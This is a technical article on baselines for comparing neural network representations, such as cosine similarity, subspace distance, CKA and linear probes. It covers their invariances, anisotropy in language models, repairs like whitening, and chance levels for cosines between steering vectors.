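# Cosine similarity, subspace distance, centred kernel alignment and linear probes as baselines for comparing neural representations

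## What is compared, and which differences should not count

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a unit. A layer's activations together form the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers compare representations to find out whether two networks with different random starting weights have learned the same thing, what fine-tuning (further training of a trained model on new data) has changed, or whether one model handles two kinds of prompt differently.

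The usual baselines are cosine similarity, subspace distance, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and linear probes. A new measure is worth having only if it explains something that these four do not. Each measure suits a different question, and two of them are meaningless when the networks do not share a coordinate system.

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps one vector of activations for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each layer takes a linear projection of the total as input and adds its output to the total. The stream has hundreds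 of units in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream.

### The representation matrix

A representation matrix contains the activations of one network layer for n inputs, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's d units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, made from the same inputs, and returns a score. The score depends on the inputs as well as the networks, so different inputs may give a different score.

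Suppose a layer has two units, and three inputs A, B and C produce these activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The column means are 2 and 3. Centring subtracts them, leaving only the differences between inputs. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this makes any later measure invariant to translation, so adding the same constant vector to every row does not change the result.

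The Gram matrix holds the inner product of every pair of rows. For the centred rows of A and C it is 1×0 + (−2)×2 = −4, and the whole table is:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The Gram matrix has one row and one column for each of the n inputs, so a 500-unit layer and a 4,000-unit layer have Gram matrices of the same shape. It also determines the distance between every pair of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write the squared distance as the sum of the two inputs' diagonal entries minus twice the entry for the pair, which for A and B gives 5 + 1 − 2(−1) = 8.

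Centring doesn't change these distances, but it can greatly change angles. The cosine between B and C is 0.998 before centring and exactly 0 afterwards, because all of their apparent similarity came from the offset (2, 3) that the three inputs share. Shi and colleagues also scale each row to unit length before they build the Gram matrix, which discards the size of each activation vector. Choices like these can change a score as much as the choice of measure does, so a reported score means little if the reader doesn't know them.

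### Four questions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors may be activations for two prompts, or activation changes, meaning differences between two activation vectors, for instance before and after fine-tuning.

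Subspace distance compares whole sets of activations, which may come from different inputs. Activations from a thousand prompts about chemistry might vary mostly along a few dozen directions out of 4,000, and those from a thousand prompts about law along a few dozen others. Subspace distance measures how closely the subspaces spanned by these two groups of directions coincide. It is based on the principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among the directions that remain, and so on.

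CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, such as whether both place A near B and far from C. It is the cosine between the networks' centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector, and is computed without pairing units in one network with units in the other.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, so it requires labels for that property. Its accuracy shows whether the property can be decoded linearly from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

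Of the four measures, only cosine similarity changes when every centred row in the example is rotated by 90 degrees, which moves A from (1, −2) to (2, 1). The cosine between the old and new rows is 0 for all three inputs. The Gram matrix is unchanged, so CKA is 1. Both versions span the same plane, so the subspace distance is 0. A newly trained probe does as well as before. Someone who reported only the cosine would conclude that the two representations have nothing in common.

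### Rotation, rescaling and invertible maps

An invariance is a transformation of the activations that leaves a measure's value unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues require a measure to be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the researcher considers two representations equivalent. A measure with too little invariance can report a difference when the units have only been renumbered. One with too much can miss differences that matter. In their example, a measure that ignores the order of a classifier's output columns would treat two classifiers as equivalent even when each gives 100% probability to a different class.

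Three invariances matter for the four baselines.

- Rotation and reflection (orthogonal transformations) preserve every length, angle and distance between inputs. Renumbering the units is a special case.
- Uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Distances grow or shrink together and their proportions stay as they were.
- An invertible linear map is any mixing and stretching of the units that another linear map can reverse. It can change both angles and the proportions of distances.

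The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set out this argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* before arguing against it. Suppose a fully connected layer with weights W follows the representation matrix X, so that its output depends on X only through the product XW. Replacing X with XM, for any invertible matrix M, and W with M⁻¹W leaves the product and everything downstream unchanged. In the example, stretching unit 1 tenfold raises the squared distance from A to B from 8 to 404 and that from A to C from 17 to 116, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. A next layer that divides its weights on unit 1 by ten still computes exactly what it computed before.

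Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a stretch affects training, even if it does not affect the finished function. In the linear case, gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the solution depends on scale if training stops early. They also find that networks with different random initialisations develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), so scale carries information that recurs across networks. A measure that ignores invertible maps discards this information. It gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest, and it cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. Rotation does not raise the same problem, because with random Gaussian initial weights, training on rotated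 activations yields the same distribution of training trajectories as training on the originals. Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue that a measure should be invariant only to rotation and uniform rescaling.

For transformers, the architecture gives a second reason to stop at rotation, at least in the residual stream. A normalisation step, often RMSNorm, divides each vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer uses it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that if the whole stream is multiplied by a rotation G and a positive number g, RMSNorm removes g and keeps G. The model's function is unchanged if every weight matrix that takes input from the stream absorbs the inverse of G and every matrix that adds to the stream gains a factor gG. The weights cannot compensate for a general stretch in this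 way, because it changes the size of different vectors by different factors, so the division alters the result. RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each unit, which would break the symmetry, but Li and Shen restore it exactly by folding the gain into the next weight matrix.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the transformations that leave a transformer's function unchanged by component. Inside an attention head, any invertible map can be applied to the queries if the keys undergo the compensating map. In the hidden layer of an MLP with the common GELU activation function, only reordering the units preserves the function. The answer to the old dispute over the right invariance therefore depends on where in the network the activations come from. A rotation-invariant measure suits the residual stream, but in an MLP's hidden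 layer it ignores rotations that would change the function.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream acquire special significance in trained models, although in theory they should have none. It rules out layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to the Adam optimiser, which normalises the update for each coordinate separately. Kornblith and colleagues' argument about training concerns plain gradient descent, whereas Adam's behaviour depends on how the coordinates are rotated. A measure that ignores rotation is unsuitable for questions about particular units.

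### When two representations share coordinates

Cosine similarity and subspace distance assume that unit 17 in one representation is the same as unit 17 in the other. This is trivially true within one layer of one model. It also holds between layers of one residual stream, in the limited sense that a single rotation G applies to all the layers.

A model's coordinates usually stay similar enough through fine-tuning for its activations before and after to be compared directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token position, then averages the differences over 10,000 samples of unrelated text. When these averages are translated into tokens, the tokens often indicate the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking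 yielded "Culinary". The study covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. If fine-tuning had rotated the coordinates substantially, the differences would mostly have reflected that rotation. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) finds that neuron-level activation patterns change little in three model families.

Checkpoints from the same training run may not share a coordinate system if many training steps separate them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared Pythia-70m, a small language model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run. A sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of features) explained 91% of the variance at the checkpoint it was trained on, but did worse than a constant guess on the other. After one fitted rotation, it explained 73%. A quick check is to fit the best rotation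 between two checkpoints on some inputs and see whether it improves the match on others.

Networks trained from different random seeds do not share coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) shows that when an autoencoder with a two-unit bottleneck is retrained several times on images of handwritten digits, the distances between digits stay roughly the same while their absolute positions change. McCann finds the same in nine Pythia-70m seeds. The fitted rotations between seeds look like random draws, and renumbering the units barely improves the match. Without alignment, the explained variance is below zero at most layers, and a single rotation raises it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

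Treating separately trained networks as the same up to rotation is a useful approximation, but it can fail, and that recovery is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In McCann's smaller test model, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the same test, so a high score shows mainly that the rotation lined up the directions of large variance. After rotation, the activity of individual features still correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average between Pythia seeds. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) concludes, from five seeds each of several autoencoders, that no single invariance unifies their representations. Shi and colleagues offer a reason, with a proof for linear autoencoders. The output layer of a linear autoencoder can undo any invertible map, so the task does not fix the distances between inputs, and whether those distances agree across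 runs depends on the training procedure.

A coordinate-dependent measure can show a large difference between representations that differ only by a rotation. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the layer-12 activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a change that later weights can be adjusted to cancel. The summed squared difference from the original activations rose to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision.

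The alternative is to align the representations before comparing them. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that brings one representation matrix closest to the other, and the remaining distance is the Procrustes distance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matches sentences between language models that were each trained on a single language. Matching on raw coordinates finds the right partner 0.2% of the time, and matching after a single rotation finds it 88.7% of the time. An unrestricted affine map leaves a smaller error (0.44 against 0.69) but retrieves fewer correct partners, which is some evidence that the shared structure lies in the angles. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also uses a rotation, estimated from 600 unlabelled passages, to move fitted probes between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a Procrustes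 map when widths differ, and padding the narrower matrix with zeros is another option. A rotation for 512 units has 130,816 free parameters, so any score computed after alignment needs inputs that were not used to fit the alignment.

The conditions for using each measure without prior alignment are these:

| Measure | Required inputs | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Invertible linear map |
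| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | Two vectors in shared coordinates | Unchanged only if both vectors undergo the same one | Unchanged | Changes |
| Subspace distance | Two sets of activations in shared coordinates; inputs may differ | Unchanged only if both sets undergo the same one | Unchanged | Changes |
| Linear CKA | The same inputs in the same order; coordinates and widths may differ | Unchanged, even if each side undergoes its own | Unchanged | Changes |
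| Linear probe, trained afresh on each side | Activations and labels; coordinates and widths may differ | Unchanged | Unchanged if training puts no penalty on large weights | Unchanged if training puts no penalty on large weights |

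## Cosine similarity between activations

For two activation vectors u and v in a layer with d units, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Each coordinate i contributes its own term, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and the terms add up exactly to the cosine. For the uncentred activations of inputs B (1, 3) and C (2, 5) in the earlier example, unit 1 contributes 0.117 and unit 2 contributes 0.881, which gives the total of 0.998.

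In a wide layer, one coordinate can supply almost all of the inner product between two activations. Suppose a layer has 768 units, where one is always 180 and the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. For any two tokens, the large coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to the inner product, while the other 767 products have random signs and mostly cancel. Each vector's squared length is about 32,400 + 767 × 0.77² = 32,855, so two unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 32,400 / 32,855 = 0.986. The cosine is 1 if the tokens agree on all 767 other coordinates, and still about 0.97 if they have exactly opposite values on all of them.

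These numbers come from measurements of the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, in *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021). The average cosine there is 0.884, somewhat below the worked figure, because the real dominant coordinate also varies from token to token. That coordinate still accounts for 97% of the average.

### Dominant coordinates in older models

A representation is anisotropic if activations for unrelated inputs tend to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to know whether anisotropy belongs to the whole space or to a few coordinates. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers of 768 units, and averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random token pairs. One strongly affected layer from each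 model shows the pattern:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top one | Variance explained without top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 3% | 2% |

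The last two columns matter more than the shares because a coordinate that is large but constant raises every cosine by a similar amount, and the other coordinates still determine which pairs score higher. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore deleted the top coordinates, recomputed all the cosines and checked how much of the variance in the original scores the new ones explained. In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, the new scores explain almost none of the variance after one coordinate out of 768 is deleted. In GPT-2's last layer, this takes three deletions. They also list results for five deletions, but these match the three-deletion results to three decimal places for every layer of every transformer, so one column is probably a copying error. In Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector, the scores after five deletions still explain at least 93% of the variance.

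Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine also dominate the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed, over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. Dominant coordinates often did affect predictions more than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine, so a cosine score greatly overstates their function. This mismatch was smaller in BERT, and Kovaleva and colleagues reported in the same year that removing BERT's outlier coordinates harms the model.

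Much of the information in these coordinates is about position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the activations of two tokens that each start a text have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

### Newer models

Those four models are now history, and later ones vary a great deal. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. The most useful predictor of trouble was the share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate:

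| Model | Variance in top coordinate | Average cosine of random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.466 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.4% | 0.018 |

Nine models had more than 1% of their variance in one coordinate. For these, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values improved the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average, from a cosine baseline of 0.324. For the other ten, the best alternative improved on cosine by 0.001. The size of the gain had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the concentration of variance (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case), but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. For example, random pairs have a higher average cosine in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, but no coordinate dominates in E5-large, so cosine still ranks its pairs correctly.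 A high average cosine is therefore a reason to look at the coordinates, but does not by itself show that the ranking of pairs is wrong.

Parupudi also tested this explanation by removing the ten directions of greatest variance from the nine affected models. This raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they contain. The exact gains may not hold for token-level comparisons in a current model, because the newest models tested date from 2024 and the task is ranking sentences.

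In current language models, the first token often needs separate treatment. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, followed it through Qwen3-4B. It looks like any other token until layer 7, where its activations grow to hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. From then on, its vector keeps nearly the same direction whatever the text is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this persistence to the residual stream, where later layers add to the outlier instead of overwriting it. The cosine between two prompts' first tokens is therefore close to 1 and contains almost no information about the prompts. Averaging activations over all positions doesn't help, because the first token's vector dominates the average. The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out.

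Future architectures may not remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the output. Training produced the same first-token outlier inside that channel. The models are small, but the result suggests that the outlier is useful.

Results can also depend on which vector a researcher takes from the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated subjects in Mamba, a model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the sentences' final states, but 0.453 between their averaged token outputs.

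Anisotropy also widens the spread of cosine scores between unrelated vectors, even when those scores average zero. For vectors with no preferred direction in d dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what adjacent layers of a 4,096-unit Llama model add to the residual stream for different tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice as large. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests treating the inverse of the variance as an effective number of dimensions, which is roughly 940 here. A cosine of 0.1 between such vectors is therefore about three standard deviations from chance, rather than the six it would be with no preferred direction. A permutation test measures the spread directly for any given pair of datasets.

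### When training leaves the scales arbitrary

So far the coordinates have been taken as given. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, point out that some training objectives do not determine the scale of each coordinate at all. Their case is a recommender system that learns a matrix A, which turns a user's history into a user vector, and a matrix B with one row b_i per item. Predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ, and so does the penalty on large weights in one common objective. Let D be any diagonal matrix with positive entries:

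1. (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ, so AD and BD⁻¹ fit the data exactly as well as A and B.
2. The vector for item i changes from b_i to b_i D⁻¹.
3. The cosine between items i and j becomes b_i D⁻² b_jᵀ / (‖b_i D⁻¹‖ ‖b_j D⁻¹‖), which depends on D.

The objective has the same value for every permitted D, so it doesn't determine the cosines. The choice of D can change them greatly. In the running example, stretching unit 1 tenfold changes the centred cosine between A and C from −0.89 to −0.20. Steck and colleagues show that when the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted D makes every pair of different items orthogonal, which would mean that no item resembles any other.

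A second common objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This fixes D and determines the vectors up to a rotation, which does not change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the best cosines for measuring similarity of meaning. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers may be regularised differently, but their proofs cover only linear models.

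*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a general D breaks the constraint, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely. Normalising after training does not help, because D has already changed the directions. But the published proof misses a case. If the items are at (±1, ±1)/√2 and D⁻² has diagonal entries 1.5 and 0.5, every vector keeps length 1, yet the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 rises from 0 to 0.5. The result holds when the vectors of squared coordinates span the whole space, which is likely when there are many more items than dimensions.

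The two positions are compatible because they concern different models. Steck and colleagues' warning applies to embeddings trained through raw dot products, and Bouhsine's defence to models whose loss uses normalised vectors, such as CLIP and most sentence encoders. The hidden activations of a language model belong to neither group, and whether cosine similarity is suitable for them depends on where in the network they come from.

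*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that cosine similarities can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Cain inserted an invertible map before the final linear layer of small image classifiers and its inverse into that layer's weights. Predictions did not change, but cosines between test images moved by an average of 0.133 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.050 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both networks, about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either set was 0.72). The experiment shows that the architecture permits such changes, but not that ordinary training runs differ by maps of this kind.

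Cosines are more reliable in a transformer's residual stream, where RMSNorm stops later weights from compensating for a general stretch. They are not reliable inside an attention head, where a compensating map of the keys can cancel any invertible map of the queries. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, restricts these maps to a separate rotation and rescaling of each pair of coordinates, but they can still change the cosines. Cosines between vectors taken after a normalisation layer's learned gain have a similar problem, because the next weight matrix can absorb the gain.

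KeyDiff saves memory by using cosines between keys to choose which tokens to delete from a model's cache. Yao and colleagues note that it can delete different tokens under two parameter settings that compute the same function. To avoid this, they propose measuring the distance between keys k₁ and k₂ as the average of (qᵀ(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q that the model produces. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other.

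One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, and ask only that anyone who generalises from that geometry first show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which seems a fair requirement.

### The choice of inner product

Applying a matrix T to the activations before taking their cosine is the same as keeping the original activations and replacing the inner product uᵀv with uᵀMv, where M = TᵀT. Choosing among the arbitrary scales therefore means choosing M, which ordinary cosine sets to the identity.

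Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that next-word training does not determine the cosine similarities between a language model's vectors. The model scores each candidate word y by the inner product of the context's final vector λ with the word's output vector γ(y), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

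Park and colleagues choose M by adding a requirement about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. For example, a word for a monarch can be English or French and can refer to a man or a woman: king, queen, roi, reine. Directions for such concepts should be orthogonal. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Together these lead to a "causal inner product",

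⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The derivation leaves d free parameters, one per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a principle for it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests the causal inner product on 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs of causally separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product and, surprisingly, under the ordinary one too. The causal inner product did better on particular pairs. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words no longer overlapped with those of unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked.

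*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can make other directions nearly orthogonal too. Orthogonality between separable concepts is therefore weak support for the causal inner product. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, provide better evidence because their inner products remain clearly non-zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds practical support, finding that features learned from the output vectors made sense only after the vectors had been rescaled in this way. All of this evidence concerns the output vectors and the final layer. Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where most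 comparisons take place, and there is no obvious reason to use the covariance of the output vectors there.

### Repairs and what they discard

For intermediate layers, researchers usually correct the activations and then compute ordinary cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the resulting cosines matched human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. It makes sense to try them in the following order.

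Centring comes first because it discards the least, removing only the mean that all inputs share. The mean should come from one reference set for both sides of a comparison, since centring two groups separately erases the average difference between them. Taking the difference between two activation vectors also cancels a shared offset, so cosines between activation changes are not affected by that offset. Centring helped in most of the models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot. Suppose the coordinate with mean 180 had a standard deviation of 60. After centring, two typical tokens on the same side of the mean would have a cosine of about 0.89, and two on opposite sides about −0.89. The average over all pairs would be zero, so the layer would pass a test for anisotropy even though one coordinate still determined nearly every cosine.

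Standardising handles that case by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. It was the most successful correction in the comparison and improved results for every model, except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, which suggests that the apparent decline of meaning in late layers was mostly an artefact of cosine. However, standardising discards differences in scale between coordinates, so a unit that barely varies counts as much as one that varies widely. It also makes the cosine depend on the coordinate system, so rotating all the activations together changes the result.

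Full whitening removes this dependence by also rescaling the activations along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations does not change this value. But whitening discards all information about which directions vary most, which Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to keep. It also requires more inputs than units, because otherwise Σ has no inverse.

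Removing the top principal components deletes the directions of greatest variance, along with whatever the model encodes in them, and leaves the rest unchanged. A common rule is to remove one component for every hundred dimensions, or seven for a 768-unit layer, but the result is sensitive to the number removed. In RoBERTa, removing one worked better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's final layer no number helped much. In Parupudi's ten models with well-spread activations, removing ten components lowered cosine similarity's correlation with the labels by 0.014. This repair is therefore worth applying only after checking that a few directions dominate.

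Rank correlation is the last resort when there is no reference set for estimating a mean or covariance. Each vector's coordinates are replaced by their ranks from smallest to largest, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. This discards all magnitudes within a vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest rank. Like standardising, it depends on the coordinate system. The dominant coordinates still have some influence because they tend to hold the top or bottom rank in every vector. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, rank correlation beat raw cosine in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

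## Comparing activation changes

Researchers compare activation changes to find out whether two prompts, two concepts or two rounds of training move a model in the same direction.

### From pairs of prompts to one vector

A pair of prompts that differ only in the property of interest gives one activation change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offered Llama 2-7B-Chat a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Subtracting the patient activations from the impatient ones, at the answer letter, gives a change h⁺ − h⁻. The average over n such pairs is the mean-difference vector:

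s = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The difference-in-means vector equals the mean of the impatient activations minus the mean of the patient ones. Researchers call it a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to push the model toward impatience. The vector also encodes anything else that differs consistently between the two prompts. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would partly encode the difference between the letters A and B.

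To study fine-tuning, researchers can compare a model's activation vectors on the same text before and after training. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B through an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 token positions, half from the training data and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On three tasks, nearly all the cosines between these vectors were close to 1 or −1. The adapter had learned to add a vector along a single direction regardless of the text, much like a steering vector.

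An offset c shared by two activations cancels when one is subtracted from the other: (h⁺ + c) − (h⁻ + c) = h⁺ − h⁻. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. Centring changes these cosines greatly but leaves the steering vectors unchanged, because they are differences between activations. However, subtraction removes only what both activations share. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, that vector remains when the original activations are subtracted from the fine-tuned ones.

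### What to report

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a report should also give the length of the mean change divided by the typical length of an activation in that layer. The median is a sensible choice for this, excluding the first token because its activation is extremely large. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used this scale to steer the emotion in the voice of Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at once. Steering worked best with a vector 0.30 times the median activation length (somewhat less in deeper layers). With longer vectors, the speech lost intelligibility faster than the emotion improved.

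The second quantity measures how well individual changes agree with their mean, as the average cosine between each change and s. Even unrelated changes show some agreement, because each change is part of the mean. If n changes have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their mean, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for 10. Comparing each change with the mean of the others avoids this problem.

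Braun also divides the average length of the individual changes by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 when all the changes point the same way and grows as they cancel out. For changes of equal length it is exactly the inverse of the agreement, so the two numbers give much the same information.

The third quantity is the cosine similarity between the change and other changes, such as those for a different concept or fine-tuning run. This is usually the main result, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what similarity to expect by chance.

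### Two chance levels

The simplest chance level, given earlier, is for vectors with no preferred direction (isotropic vectors), whose cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. If we rotate the coordinates so that a fixed direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the cosine averages zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact distribution and uses three standard deviations, which cover over 99.7% of random pairs, as its significance threshold.

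A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so real changes are not isotropic. We get a better chance level by drawing both vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the covariance of the data. Let λ₁ to λ_d be the eigenvalues of that covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components.

1. The inner product of the two vectors is a sum of one product per component, and its variance is Σλᵢ².
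2. The squared length of each vector is about Σλᵢ.
3. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about √(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ.

This standard deviation equals one over the square root of the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the data effectively use. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the participation ratio is d and the standard deviation matches the isotropic case. If the participation ratio is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, nine times the isotropic value. Averaging over n pairs does not lower this chance level, because it divides every eigenvalue by n and leaves the participation ratio unchanged. The covariance should be estimated from changes of the same kind as those being compared, for example differences between unrelated pairs of prompts.

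The choice matters a great deal in practice. Zeng and colleagues computed steering vectors for the same concept from text and from images in UniAR, whose layers have 4,096 units. The table gives their cosines in standard deviations from zero, first for isotropic directions and then for an illustrative participation ratio of 50:

| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors | Standard deviations, isotropic | Standard deviations, participation ratio 50 |
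| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful to chaotic | 0.14 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Clean to dirty | 0.20 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Young to old | 0.31 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Sad to happy | 0.47 | 30 | 3.3 |

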